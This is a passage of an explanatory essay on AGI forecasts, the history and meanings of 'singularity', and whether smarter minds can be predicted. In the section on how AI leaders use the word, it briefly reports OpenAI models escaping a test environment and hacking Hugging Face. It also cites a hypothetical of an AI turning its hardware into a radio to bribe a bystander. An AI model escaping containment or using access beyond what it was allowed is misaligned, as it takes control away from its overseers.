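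Sanders and his main critic agreed that they differed most over how much AI would speed up its own development. The paper says that earlier technologies also helped to improve themselves without causing explosive progress. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, but British economic growth per person never exceeded 1% a year in the eighteenth century. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, and progress in chips did not suddenly jump. Sanders added that AI companies were limited by what they were willing to spend, since they could already hire millions of clever people and didn't.

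### The premises in December 2026

Evidence from the past year weakens that last premise. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has about doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which is the kind of feedback that, on this premise, was unlikely before transformative AGI. Toby Ord reads the same evidence as showing a smaller but still noticeable effect from AI. An AI company can also copy its AI systems and set a thousand of them to work overnight, which it can't do with the people it hires.

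The 16% for cheap inference also looks much too low. It came from comparing AGI to a brain and estimating that AGI would need 100,000 to a million H100s. No company runs a single copy of its AI on nearly that many chips, yet these systems now write most of the leading companies' code and solve research problems in mathematics. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold reduction takes four and a half years. At the fourfold a year that Genewein and colleagues assume, it takes a little over eight, which from mid-2023 would be late 2031. But these rates apply to things AI can already do. Nobody knows what it will cost to run a system that can do the rest, and the most capable systems are usually the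 most expensive.

The paper's forecast about learning has been about half right. Developers now train AI by trial and error on a huge scale, with many copies working in parallel, but mainly in areas such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. The paper predicted that pattern, contrasting chess, in which an AI could play 44 million games in nine hours, with driving, in which collecting the training data takes years and costs billions of dollars. Hassabis says continuous learning on the job is still unsolved, and Naam's figures suggest that agents do much worse at real work than on benchmarks.

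Self-driving cars have improved since 2023, when the authors cited driving as evidence that AI struggles with unusual situations. Waymo now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week, Fortune reported in November 2026 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* The company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. But California barred Waymo's cars from freeways that month after several entered a construction closure. In the 2023 debate, Sanders said he would raise his forecast if, by 2030, self-driving cars were better than people on a wide range of measures, not just crashes, or could quickly learn the signs and rules of new places. Waymo's crash record meets part of the first condition.

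The premises about the physical world have changed least. Nobody makes anywhere near 40 million humanoid robots a year, and a chip factory still takes years to build. The ten years Hinton allowed have passed, and hospitals still employ radiologists. But more than three of the twenty years have also passed without a disaster large enough to stop AI development. If the risks in the last five steps are spread evenly over the period, the chance of avoiding them all until 2043 has risen from 38% to about 45%.

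These changes raise the paper's estimate only modestly. Raising the probability of cheap inference from 16% to 90% brings the total to 2.2%. Also raising algorithms to 90% and fast learning to 80% brings it to 6.7%. Even if all three were certain, the original figures for robots, factories and disruptions would hold the total to 10%. Anyone defending a very low estimate therefore has to rely on manufacturing and politics, and on AI being unable to greatly speed up manufacturing before 2043.

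### A missing ingredient

The other argument for a low probability is that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his part in developing neural networks, holds this view. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for twelve years before leaving to found AMI Labs, which is trying a different approach. He told an audience at Brown University that hundreds of billions of dollars depended on language models reaching human level, an idea he called "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). In an interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, he said that there was clearly a market for language models, but that they would not lead to anything like human intelligence.

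He thinks they lack a world model, an internal model of how things behave that lets a system work out the consequences of an action before taking it. According to Fortune (2026), he argued at Davos in January that people can plan because they can predict what their actions will do, and that AI will need experience of the real world to do the same. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. This teaches it a lot about the world, but only what people have written down, and people don't write down most of what a small child knows about pushing, pouring and dropping things.

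LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), learns largely from video. It converts the video into a more abstract description and predicts how that description will change. It doesn't predict every pixel of the next frame, because most of that detail is unpredictable and doesn't matter. If a glass is falling off a table, the system should predict that it will break without having to predict where each splinter will land. A system that can make such predictions for several possible actions can compare the predicted results and choose an action, which is a simple form of planning.

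He supports this by comparing how much data language models and children take in. According to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, a typical language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens (pieces of words), which would take a person 400,000 years to read at twelve hours a day, but a four-year-old has taken in more raw data than that through sight and touch. As a rough check, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's paper puts the input from a person's senses at about 100 million bits a second, which comes to 6.3 × 10¹⁵ bits over four years of twelve-hour days. At the paper's 16 bits per token, the text comes to 4.8 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child has received about 13 times as much.

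The implications of that comparison are less clear, because much of what a child sees is nearly identical from one second to the next, whereas text is a compressed record of what people found worth saying. Children who are born blind miss most of this visual input and still grow up with normal intelligence. The comparison does suggest that video holds a large supply of data that text-trained models have not used. But AI companies can use that data too, and already train their models on images and video as well as text. Google DeepMind is also building its own world models. That makes LeCun's claim harder to test, because people may keep calling a system a language model long after it stops learning mainly from language.

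One part of LeCun's case has not held up. In the interview Xataka describes, he said that a language model was a system with an enormous memory, not one that invents new solutions. AI based on such models has since solved open problems in mathematics. LeCun could reply that mathematics is made of symbols, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports him saying that these models handle sequences of symbols well. That is a reasonable defence of the view that they don't understand the physical world, but not of the view that they can't invent anything. In September 2026 he was still telling students in Paris that language models were very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports.

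LeCun is much less sceptical about the date than about the method. In October 2024 he thought AI could reach human level in "a decade or so" through world models, according to *Meta’s AI chief says world models are key to ‘human-level AI’* (2024). That would be around 2034, within the range Hassabis gave in January 2026. LeCun also has a financial interest in this view, as AMI Labs has raised about a billion dollars based on it.

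So the missing-ingredient argument does not lead to a low probability by itself. Let *s* be the chance that current methods are enough, *a* the chance that they would then produce AGI by 2035, and *b* the chance that, if they are not enough, somebody finds and develops what is missing in time:

chance of AGI by 2035 = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Somebody who is 80% sure that LeCun is right about language models has an *s* of 20%. If *a* is 90% and *b* is 30%, the chance of AGI by 2035 is still 42%. To get below 10%, they would have to be nearly certain both that current methods will fail and that a replacement will take more than nine years. Most respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling would be enough, but the survey didn't cover how long a replacement would take.

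Past ideas in AI have developed at very different speeds. Researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. ChatGPT followed five years later, and by Karpathy's account coding agents began to work well after eight. A new idea that appeared in 2027 and also took eight years would be ready in 2035, just in time for the forecast. LeCun's convolutional neural network, a design for recognising images, took much longer. He built it in the late 1980s, but such networks did not dominate the field until after 2012, because they needed more computing power and data than were available earlier. Both are now far more plentiful, so the transformer is probably the better guide. But two examples are limited evidence, and they leave out the promising ideas that never worked.

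### Other sceptics and what they have put a date on

Well-known sceptics seldom give a probability, and their dates often concern something other than AGI by 2035. Gary Marcus expects no AGI this decade, but that forecast doesn't cover 2030 to 2035. He has also long argued that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a Pulitzer-worthy book and making a Nobel-worthy discovery. Marcus put up $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000. At those odds, his side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks AI has more than a 9% chance of falling short, so the bet is very weak evidence of how sceptical he is.

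Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review it every year. He predicted that before 2048 no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog, and that before 2050 none would understand itself or people as a six-year-old does. These are among the clearest long-range dates a prominent sceptic has given. However, they are about robots, and a system could meet most definitions of AGI without seeming as attentive or faithful as a dog.

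The economist Robin Hanson asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had progressed towards human ability in the previous twenty years. A typical answer, he reports in *The Age of Em* (2016), was 5% to 10%, which implies that the full progression would take two to four centuries. An advantage of this method is that researchers report what they have seen instead of guessing about the future. But it assumes a steady pace, and AI has improved far more at language, vision and programming in the ten years since the book appeared than that pace would allow.

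François Chollet is the sceptic who has changed his forecast most clearly. He designed the ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, because he thought language models mostly repeated memorised patterns. When newer models that reason step by step began to solve the puzzles, he accepted that they had some real ability to handle new problems. In 2025 he shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, or around 2030. Karpathy still holds his long forecast but has given up one of his reasons for it.

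### How much of the gap is about definitions

The Open Philanthropy contest helps answer this because the authors and the judges used the same wording and the same date. The judges' range of 10% to 45% is roughly 25 to 110 times the authors' 0.4%. Some judges may have read the requirement for large-scale deployment more loosely, but most of the gap must come from different views of the world. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed later that year faced a fairly similar bar, without the deployment requirement. Linear interpolation between their dates gives about 42% by 2043 when the question was about tasks and 13% when it was about occupations.

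Changing the definition of AGI also changes the probability greatly, even if the underlying estimates stay the same. If AGI need not be cheap, have a robot body or exist in large numbers, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own figures give 9%. If it may also take as long as a person to learn a job, only the algorithms and the five possible disruptions remain as factors, and the figures give 23%, more than fifty times the probability the two authors published.

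But that 23% is for 2043, and many forecasters now give more than 50% for AGI by 2035. The definition can't explain the rest of the gap. Part of it exists because the paper dates from 2023, before AI was of much use to AI researchers. Most of the remainder is disagreement about whether AI can speed up its own development and whether that would also speed up work on factories, power stations and robots. Someone could believe that AI will automate AI research in 2027 and that robots will still be too scarce to do most physical work in 2043. That person would agree with the AI Futures Project about the automated researcher and with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders about transformative AGI.

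## What "singularity" means

Forecasters disagree about how capable an AI must be to count as AGI, but they all use the term for some kind of capable AI. People use "singularity" more loosely, to mean that technology keeps speeding up, that AI has begun to improve AI, or that nobody today can know what happens next. Only those who use it in the last sense are claiming a limit on prediction.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

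The mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957, is the first person known to have applied the word "singularity" to technology. In a 1958 tribute that Vinge quotes, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation they had about how technology and ways of living were changing ever faster. This seemed to be carrying humanity towards "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before.

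Mathematicians also use "essential singularity" as a technical term. The function 1/*x* has no value at *x* = 0, but its size grows steadily as *x* approaches 0. A function is much less regular near an essential singularity. For example, exp(1/*z*), where *z* is a complex number, takes every value except zero within any distance of *z* = 0, however small. Someone who knew only that *z* was very close to zero could say almost nothing about the function's value. Ulam's single sentence does not show whether von Neumann intended this comparison, though it would fit a limit on prediction rather well.

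Vinge thought that von Neumann was referring to ordinary progress, not to the creation of minds smarter than human ones, which Vinge considered the defining feature of the singularity. Without them, he expected only "a glut of technical riches" that people would never properly absorb.

The idea of smarter minds came from Good's 1965 article, which also contains his best-known forecast. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI improving AI. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge objected that such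 a machine would not be a tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good addressed how fast machines would improve but did not ask whether people could foresee the results.

Vinge asked that question partly because he wrote fiction. A novelist can make a character stronger or richer than himself just by saying so, but to show a character thinking far better than he can, he would have to come up with the thoughts himself. Vinge believed that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out what technology will really do, noticed this problem first and felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead. By 1993, it seemed to Vinge that they could not foresee even an empire spanning a few planets.

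In his own novels, Vinge avoided having to write the minds that caused the Singularity by having his characters miss the event. *The Singularity* (Brand, 1999) describes stories he wrote between 1984 and 1986, in which a few people sealed off from the passage of time come out to find everyone else gone. The records show that innovations that used to take years had started to take months and then days, after which the records stop. The characters call this the Singularity, a place where "extrapolation breaks down" and where the new models people would need are beyond human intelligence.

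Brand also found that some enthusiasts in 1999 had settled on 2035, give or take a few years, as the date of what they called the "techno-rapture". He worried that such a belief, even if false, leads people to treat anything decades away as unknowable and so stop planning for it. He also worried that it leads them to admire haste they would once have called reckless.

### Vinge's claim in 1993

In his 1993 article, Vinge defined the singularity as the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and "our old models must be discarded". He did not list the models, but he presumably meant the ordinary ways people think about the future, such as an economist's forecast of growth or a government's expectations about a rival. These all assume that humans do the inventing and make the decisions. When something smarter does both, that assumption is false, and there are no past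 cases on which to base new models.

Vinge's main analogy was with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because it works only through trials in the real world. People can imagine the results of an action before taking it, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Vinge thought that superhuman minds would do this much faster still, and would leave us as far behind as we left the other animals. He thought that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within the next century.

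How much he thought people could know about that century is less clear. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he said he had chosen the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". This goes further than the article's claim that old models must be discarded, since people may still find better ones. The article also makes several predictions about the world after the singularity. Vinge thought human extinction was possible. He expected that there would still be work for minds of roughly human ability, perhaps inside other devices, and that superhuman minds would exchange information far faster than speech allows and would copy and merge parts of themselves. He could not have had grounds for these predictions if the future were completely unknowable, so the claim about old models is easier to defend.

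### The physics behind the metaphor

When a giant star runs out of fuel, it can collapse into a black hole, an object whose gravity is so strong that light cannot escape from it. The event horizon is the boundary around the black hole from which nothing gets out. For a black hole that isn't rotating, its radius is

*r* = 2*GM*/*c*²

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the mass and *c* is the speed of light. The Sun would have to shrink to a radius of 3 kilometres to fit inside its own event horizon, and the Earth to 9 millimetres. The singularity lies at the centre, where Einstein's theory of gravity gives infinite density. Physicists generally take the infinity as a sign that the theory no longer applies there. Brand quotes Stephen Hawking's description of it as a place where both the laws of science and "our ability to predict the future would break down".

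General relativity still works at the event horizon. A traveller falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing it, and a physicist outside can calculate most of what she would meet as she falls further in, but can't observe it because no signal from inside gets out. The horizon therefore limits what people outside can observe, whereas nobody has a working theory of what happens at a singularity.

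Vinge's idea is closer to a physicist's singularity than to a horizon, although his "opaque wall" sounds like a horizon. He claims that the trends, theories and knowledge of human behaviour people use to forecast will stop working. A horizon only blocks signals, and the whole future is already hidden in that way. No signal from 2040 will reach anybody in 2026, whether or not somebody builds AGI, yet people still forecast 2040. The comparison with a horizon is apt in one respect, because people who live through the event will see what is on the other side, as the traveller who crosses a horizon does.

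Even the better comparison has a flaw. Einstein's theory fails at the centre of a black hole because it is incomplete, and physicists hope to find a better one. In Vinge's novel, better models exist but people are not intelligent enough to understand them. Nothing in physics supports that claim about human minds, so it needs a separate argument. Unlike the growth equations that some writers also call singularities, Vinge's claim does not require any quantity to become infinite.

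### Three schools

By 2007 people were using "singularity" in so many ways that Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the uses into three schools. He gave each school a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past suggests | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive | Kurzweil |
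| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Predicting such a mind takes equal intelligence, so the future after it exists is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can create still smarter ones, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, so AI surges to superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

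The core claims fit together without contradiction. If technology is accelerating, smarter minds may arrive sooner than intuition suggests. If those minds can improve themselves, change will speed up again, and a world changing that fast under the direction of minds unlike ours will probably be very strange.

The strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who uses Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to describe the computers of 2099. If that person also expects AI to become smarter than humans well before then, they are claiming to know how minds smarter than their own will design chips, which the strong event-horizon claim rules out.

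They also contradict the strong claim about an intelligence explosion, because the two-year doubling time comes from a world where human engineers do the designing. Vinge imagined minds that differ a million-fold in speed. Engineers who thought a million times faster than people would do two years of thinking in about a minute, and 46 doublings' worth in less than an hour. Building factories and testing chips would take much longer, and physical limits would probably stop the doublings before the forty-sixth, but there would be no reason to expect each doubling to still take two years.

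The strong versions of the event horizon and the intelligence explosion also contradict each other. Anyone who says that AI will improve itself rapidly until it approaches physical limits is predicting what minds smarter than theirs will do, which is impossible under the strong version of the event horizon.

Someone can still use a trend to predict when AGI will arrive and believe that nobody can predict what happens afterward. They contradict themselves only if they extend the trend beyond the arrival of smarter minds. Vinge was consistent, since he used the steady growth of computing power to date the event and did not extend the trend past it. But a person who accepts the strong event-horizon claim and expects superintelligence by 2035 cannot consistently forecast economic growth in 2040.

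Yudkowsky disliked definitions of the singularity that come without an argument. One old definition, the time when technology develops fastest, gives nobody a reason to care when it happens. He also disliked the vague idea that something enormous is coming and that only cranks believe in it. He placed himself in the intelligence-explosion school, so he was not neutral, and his categories don't fit everyone neatly. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. That would group Kurzweil with Vinge, although Kurzweil is better known for extrapolating smooth curves to predict dates.

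### Farmers, factories and human-level AGI

A hunter-gatherer of 15,000 years ago could not have foreseen cities, writing or taxes, and a medieval farmer could not have foreseen electricity. Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and has doubled about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Someone in 1700 who extrapolated the farming-era rate would have expected the economy to grow by about a quarter by 2000.

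If a singularity is any point at which old models fail, then both farming and industry qualify. Under Vinge's full definition neither does, because farmers and factory owners were no more intelligent than their ancestors. Hunter-gatherers did not predict the modern world, but a hunter-gatherer baby raised in it would presumably learn to read and hold an ordinary job. The strong event-horizon claim goes further and implies a world that people could not understand even if someone explained it to them. There is no example of this in human history. Vinge compared the singularity to the rise of humans among the animals, but animals had made no forecasts that could fail.

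AGI that only matched human ability would not be a singularity in Vinge's sense. In the *Wired* interview he called the step from machines as smart as people to smarter ones "only a small leap", and he expected it soon afterwards. Kurzweil, who defines the singularity differently, places it sixteen years after human-level AI. We can therefore infer little about a singularity by 2035 from a forecast of AGI by 2035 unless the forecaster also says how long after AGI the singularity will come.

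Human-level AGI may become superhuman in speed without any new ideas, because a company could run the same system faster. Vinge called a mind that is superhuman only in speed "weak superhumanity". A human-like mind running a million times faster than a person would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. "Strong superhumanity" meant thinking better as well as faster. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. He thought the world after the singularity would depend on strong superhumanity, though many people who speculate about superintelligence imagine the weak kind. The difference affects how much people could understand, because they could follow the reasoning of a very fast human-like mind if they had enough time, whereas a dog with unlimited time would still not follow ours.

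Groups are harder to classify, because Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence included people working closely with machines. He thought that in 1993 a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. But if a team can count as a superhuman mind, it is hard to explain why large companies haven't counted for a century, since they can design an airliner and no individual can. One answer is that people made all of a company's important decisions, so theories about people still described it. That answer gets weaker as companies hand more decisions to AI.

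### How AI leaders use the word now

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June, Altman (2025) wrote that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Fortune (2025) interpreted the event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman wrote that AI was helping researchers build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Most of the essay, though, fits the accelerating-change sense of "singularity". He predicted AI with original insights in 2026 and useful robots in 2027, and he expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. On the strong version of Vinge's claim, nobody past the event horizon could have known this. Altman may just have meant that there was no going back, which is also true of a real event horizon.

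He called the singularity gentle because he thought it would happen "bit by bit", along an exponential curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. If something doubles every year and stands at 100 today, it gained 50 over the past year and will gain 100 over the next. Growth over the coming year is always twice that of the past year, so no particular year can be the singularity.

This contradicts Vinge less than it seems to, because change can feel manageable to the people living through it and still be unforeseeable to those who came before. Altman imagines a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago looking at modern work and concluding that we all have fake jobs. People adapted to each step between that farm and a modern office, but the farmer could not have predicted the office. Altman also found it hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035, and offered little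 more than possibilities such as the beginning of space colonization.

By July 2026 Altman was saying "We're now, like, in the singularity", days after OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defined the word as the point at which AI can improve itself. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the hack did not prove a singularity, because the models were trying to finish a task that people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. In his view, a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. This is a test of independence from human control rather than intelligence. Quiroz-Gutierrez criticizes Altman's gradual version because it lets people treat every new ability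 as a further sign that the singularity has arrived. If they do, no observation would count against it.

Hassabis closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that people would look back and realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity", and he predicted a new golden age of scientific discovery (Bonifield, 2026). A few hours later he interpreted the word as "the era that we're in" (Albergotti, 2026). He and his colleagues had debated whether to use it. In a conversation at Stanford that week, he said more specifically that he meant the new human era around the arrival of AGI (McDowell, 2026).

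That is a much lower bar than Vinge's, as it doesn't require minds smarter than people. Hassabis also compared AGI to the Industrial Revolution, with ten times the impact at ten times the speed, and there is plenty of history to draw on in thinking about that. He admitted to "huge uncertainty" and thought the world would be hard to predict more than ten years ahead, because a lot depends on what people do in the next few years. Vinge's reason was different: he thought people's choices would no longer matter most.

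Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in October that "the singularity is here". Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) shows that he meant a feedback loop in which AI speeds up discovery and the discoveries lead to better AI. This is the core claim of the intelligence-explosion school, extended to science as a whole. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) instead explains "singularity" as AI development outpacing human control. In the same lecture, Clark presented an extreme scenario from an Anthropic model in which American GDP reaches $44 trillion by 2030, up from just over $30 trillion, which implies growth of about 9% a year. Although this forecast was conditional, Clark could not have offered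 it if he thought the singularity made the future unknowable.

The payments company Stripe told investors that the singularity began on 1 January 2026, while admitting that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked" (TechSpot (2026)). Elon Musk also said that it had begun, arguing that AI is already superhuman at many things. Dario Amodei avoids the word and prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

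Musk's reason is closest to Vinge's definition because it is about intelligence. But Vinge's argument depended on greater-than-human intelligence driving progress, and an AI can be superhuman at many things without doing that. When Axios surveyed these claims in August, people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. Hassabis had told Axios in May that he saw only "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make human engineers more productive. METR's November report on Anthropic describes a faster version of much the same arrangement.

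## The argument that smarter minds cannot be predicted

Altman, Hassabis and Clark went on making forecasts while they talked of a singularity, but Vinge sometimes used the word for a future that nobody could know. The event-horizon thesis is the claim that people today cannot predict the future after smarter-than-human minds exist. Vinge's comparison between humans and other animals illustrates the thesis but doesn't prove it. An argument for it needs three premises:

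1. Minds smarter than ours will shape events.
2. To predict what a mind will do, one must be at least as smart as it is.
3. If nobody can predict a mind's actions, nobody can predict their results.

If all three premises are true, nobody today can predict the future after such minds exist. LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* argues more briefly that anyone who could always predict a superintelligence would be a superintelligence, and nobody is. This supports only the premise about matching intelligence, so a conclusion about the future still needs the other two.

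Many of the objections date from 1998, when Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them, as Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. The argument then continued for two weeks on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped technology would transform human life. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted eight of the comments as a book chapter with the same title as Hanson's account.

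### How much smarter minds would decide

The physicist Michael Nielsen doubted the premise that smarter minds will shape events. He argued that very intelligent beings may not want to run everything, and may not be able to. He gave the example of Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. Humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant form of life on Earth, because they mostly don't compete for the same things. If superintelligent machines also found a niche that people don't occupy, large parts of human life would continue, about as predictable as they are now. Vinge accepted that humans and superhumans might coexist, and added that people might not recognise a superhuman mind as a mind.

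But a being can change other creatures' lives without wanting to rule them, as people did when they cleared forests with no plans for most of the animals living there.

The philosopher Max More thought that a superintelligence would change the world more gradually than Vinge expected. To do anything physical, it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". If he was right, existing knowledge about companies and governments would stay useful for some time after superintelligence arrived. The premise would then be only partly true at first, and would become more accurate as people handed more decisions to superintelligence.

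### Naming Deep Blue's moves

A short proof from chess shows that prediction takes equal skill. If Ann could predict Deep Blue's move in any position, she could play that move herself, and so play as well as Deep Blue. Since Deep Blue beat Kasparov, she would be good enough to beat him too. Deep Blue's programmers were not that good at chess, so by making a machine that played better than they did, they gave up the ability to know its moves in advance.

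Arbital, a reference site on mathematics and AI safety, states this as a general rule. According to its *Vinge's Principle*, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any domain too complicated for perfect play.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applies the same reasoning to superintelligence, which is defined as smarter than any person. Anyone who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy claims only that nobody can predict a superintelligence's specific actions precisely and consistently, and he accepts that people may do better than chance.

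Predictions can be much better than chance without being perfect. Suppose a strong amateur guesses Deep Blue's next move correctly 60% of the time. The chance of guessing all 40 of its moves in a game is 0.6⁴⁰, or about one in 750 million. Even someone who is right 95% of the time would predict every move in only 13% of such games. This person can predict most of Deep Blue's moves but could still lose to it every time, because the few they miss may be the ones that decide the game.

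Many of a smarter person's actions are also easy to predict because the best choice is obvious. A child can predict that a physics professor will stop at a red light. The proof works only for someone who can predict everything a smarter mind does, including what it does when its intelligence makes a difference.

Another objection, from a reader of Arbital's article, is that Deep Blue is a program, so a person could predict its moves by carrying out its calculations on paper. That is true in principle, but Deep Blue could examine billions of positions, and at a minute each, a billion would take about 1,900 years. The rule therefore applies to people working without a machine and with limited time. Someone with a second copy of Deep Blue could predict the first one's moves by running the copy, but nobody can predict a superintelligence this way before it exists, because there is nothing to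 copy.

Simple, closed games are an exception. In noughts and crosses, anyone who knows the basic strategy can force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that this holds only while the opponent is restricted to the board. A machine that managed to turn its transistors into a radio could contact a bystander and offer him twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player. Every game takes place in the real world, where nobody knows all the possible moves.

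Equal intelligence doesn't make prediction possible either. Two equally good chess players can't predict each other's every move, and a program that is worse than people overall can surprise them by searching among options they would never consider. People have always lived among equals whose exact actions they couldn't foresee, and they have still been able to plan, so unpredictable actions alone don't make the future impossible to forecast.

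### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

When a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can be confident that you will get there even though you can't predict whether the car will turn left or right at the next junction. Yudkowsky uses this example in *Belief in Intelligence* to show that people can sometimes predict the outcome of a process without predicting any of the steps. You need to know that your friend wants you to catch your flight, is a competent planner and knows the roads, but not where in the city the journey starts.

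This is a counterexample to the premise that unpredictable actions have unpredictable results. A chess example on the online forum LessWrong shows this more precisely. At each turn of a game against Deep Blue, a person writes down a probability for every move it might make. If there are 20 legal moves, someone with no idea which one Deep Blue will choose can give each a 5% chance. These probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that moves given a 5% chance occur 5% of the time.

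A hypothetical player, RandomBlue, chooses each move at random, using exactly the probabilities the person wrote down for Deep Blue's moves. In any position, the person has the same beliefs about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but they expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

A simplified game shows how this can be. Suppose that every turn offers two plausible moves, one of which keeps a winning position while the other throws the game away. The person can tell which is which 90% of the time, and Deep Blue can always tell. The person therefore gives a 90% chance to the move that looks better to them, and Deep Blue does play that move 90% of the time. RandomBlue also plays it 90% of the time, but its lottery has no connection with which move is really better. It makes the right choice either when the person has judged correctly and the lottery picks the favourite, or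 when the person has judged wrongly and the lottery picks the other move:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

In this simplified game, Deep Blue always gets through 40 turns without a game-losing blunder, while RandomBlue's chance of doing so is 0.82⁴⁰, or about one in 2,800.

When Deep Blue plays the move to which the person gave only a 10% chance, the person should conclude that they misjudged the position and are worse off than they thought. But when RandomBlue plays such a move, it is a mistake nine times out of ten.

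A person can consistently hold both sets of beliefs only because they can't work out everything that follows from the rules of chess. If they could, they would always give the best move a probability of 100%, and a lottery based on those probabilities would play perfectly. Since they can't, their probabilities for single moves leave out the important fact that Deep Blue's choices depend on facts about the position that the person can't calculate.

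Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a smarter agent will do while being fairly sure that it will get what it aims at. As a chess program improves, its opponent becomes less able to predict its moves but more confident that the program will win. This contradicts the event-horizon argument's assumption that people who lose the ability to predict actions also lose the ability to predict results.

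One reader thought this had little to do with intelligence. In a comment on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, the reader pointed out that anybody can predict that about half of many fair coin tosses will be heads, even though nobody can predict a single toss. With 10,000 tosses, the share of heads will be between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time. This is correct, and it gives another reason to reject the premise about results. But while the probabilities for single tosses are enough to calculate the total, the probabilities for single moves are the same for Deep Blue and RandomBlue, so we can't use them to predict who will win. Predicting the winner also requires knowing that the programmers built Deep Blue to win and that it is good at winning.

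Both routes to a prediction give only a rough picture. Yampolskiy cites work on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of them, nobody can work out the detailed pattern without running every step, but a coarser description can still be predictable. Similarly, the prediction that Deep Blue will win fits an enormous number of final positions. It doesn't specify which pawns will be left, because Deep Blue's programmers gave it no reason to prefer one pawn to another except as a means of winning. Knowing a superintelligence's aims would help people predict their own future only if those aims, or the steps it took to achieve them, affected people.

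### Unknown goals and competing agents

Chess players all want to win, but nobody knows what a superintelligence would want. Somebody who isn't sure of its goal can still make a forecast by considering each possible goal in turn:

chance of an outcome = the sum, over all possible goals, of P(goal) × P(outcome given that goal)

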